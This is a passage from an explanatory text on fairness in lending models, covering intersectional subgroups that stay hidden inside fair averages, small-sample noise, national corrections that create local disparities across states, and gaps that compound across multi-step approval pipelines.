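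In this second round, the protected group is still better off than under the original policy, which would have approved 24% of protected applicants and 42% of the others. The constraint reduced the gap but did not keep it at zero, so the lender would have to measure it and adjust the cut-offs with each new round of applicants.

### Subgroups inside a fair average

A lender can satisfy a limit for each protected trait and still treat a combination of traits badly. Suppose half of each group are women, and the lender approves the following numbers:

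| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 44 of 200 (22%) | 124 of 200 (62%) | 168 of 400 (42%) |
| Comparison group | 166 of 300 (55%) | 86 of 300 (29%) | 252 of 600 (42%) |
| Everyone | 210 of 500 (42%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

The risk difference is 0 by group and 0 by sex, but women in the protected group get loans at barely a third of the rate of men in that group. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the risk difference for every combination of traits, because this also limits it for each trait separately, while the reverse is not true.

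Subgroups, like strata, can be too small to measure reliably. Five two-valued traits produce 32 subgroups, so 1,000 applicants would leave about 31 in each. A 42% selection rate among 31 people has a standard error of 9 points, so a 5-point limit would mostly constrain noise. An engineer has to choose a few combinations of traits with enough people in them, and use discrimination discovery methods to look for others.

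### Fair nationally, unfair locally

The same problem arises with places. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, call it Yule's effect. A correlation may exist within the parts of a population but vanish in the whole, because the correlations in the parts cancel out. The opposite happened in the Berkeley case, where an overall gap disappeared within departments.

A classifier trained on US census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 had true positive rates that differed by race. Giving each racial group its own cut-off to equalize the rates nationally brought the national gaps close to zero, but the results within states were uneven. Asian people in Connecticut went from an advantage to a disadvantage, and the reverse happened to people of "other races" in Idaho. In some states the correction reduced accuracy by as much as 10%.

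Ruggieri and colleagues then grouped the states into five clusters with similar racial makeup and corrected each cluster separately. The average size of the gaps was 0.258 without correction, 0.119 with the national correction and 0.105 with the clustered one. The national correction therefore removed more than half of the average disparity, although it harmed some groups in some states, and clustering improved on it only slightly. Some of the largest reversals probably involve few people, so chance may explain part of them. The experiment used equal opportunity rather than risk difference, but gaps can cancel in the same way under both metrics.

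Closing a national gap can create local gaps where there were none. Suppose the neighbourhood lender's two areas were states, and it approved 60% of applicants in one and 20% in the other, regardless of group. In both states, it could raise the protected group's approval rate by 12 points and lower the comparison group's by 8. This would close its 20-point national gap, but the protected group's approval rate would then be 20 points higher than the comparison group's within each state.

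Whether this is a mistake depends on why the states differ. If the first state has a stronger economy, the lender was treating similar cases alike and the correction stopped it from doing so. If the lender avoids the second state because of who lives there, the correction remedies redlining. The data alone are often not enough to tell which explanation is true, and Ruggieri and colleagues point out that most methods do not address the question.

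A limit on one classifier's risk difference also may not hold for a process with several steps. Suppose a lender runs a credit model and a fraud model, each of which passes 50% of both groups, and approves only people who pass both. If the two models always agree about applicants in the comparison group but their decisions are independent in the protected group, the lender approves 50% of the comparison group and 25% of the protected group. Each model has a risk difference of 0, but the lender's approvals have a risk difference of 25 percentage points. The engineer needs to measure the gap in the loans the lender makes, within each state and subgroup large enough to give a reliable figure.
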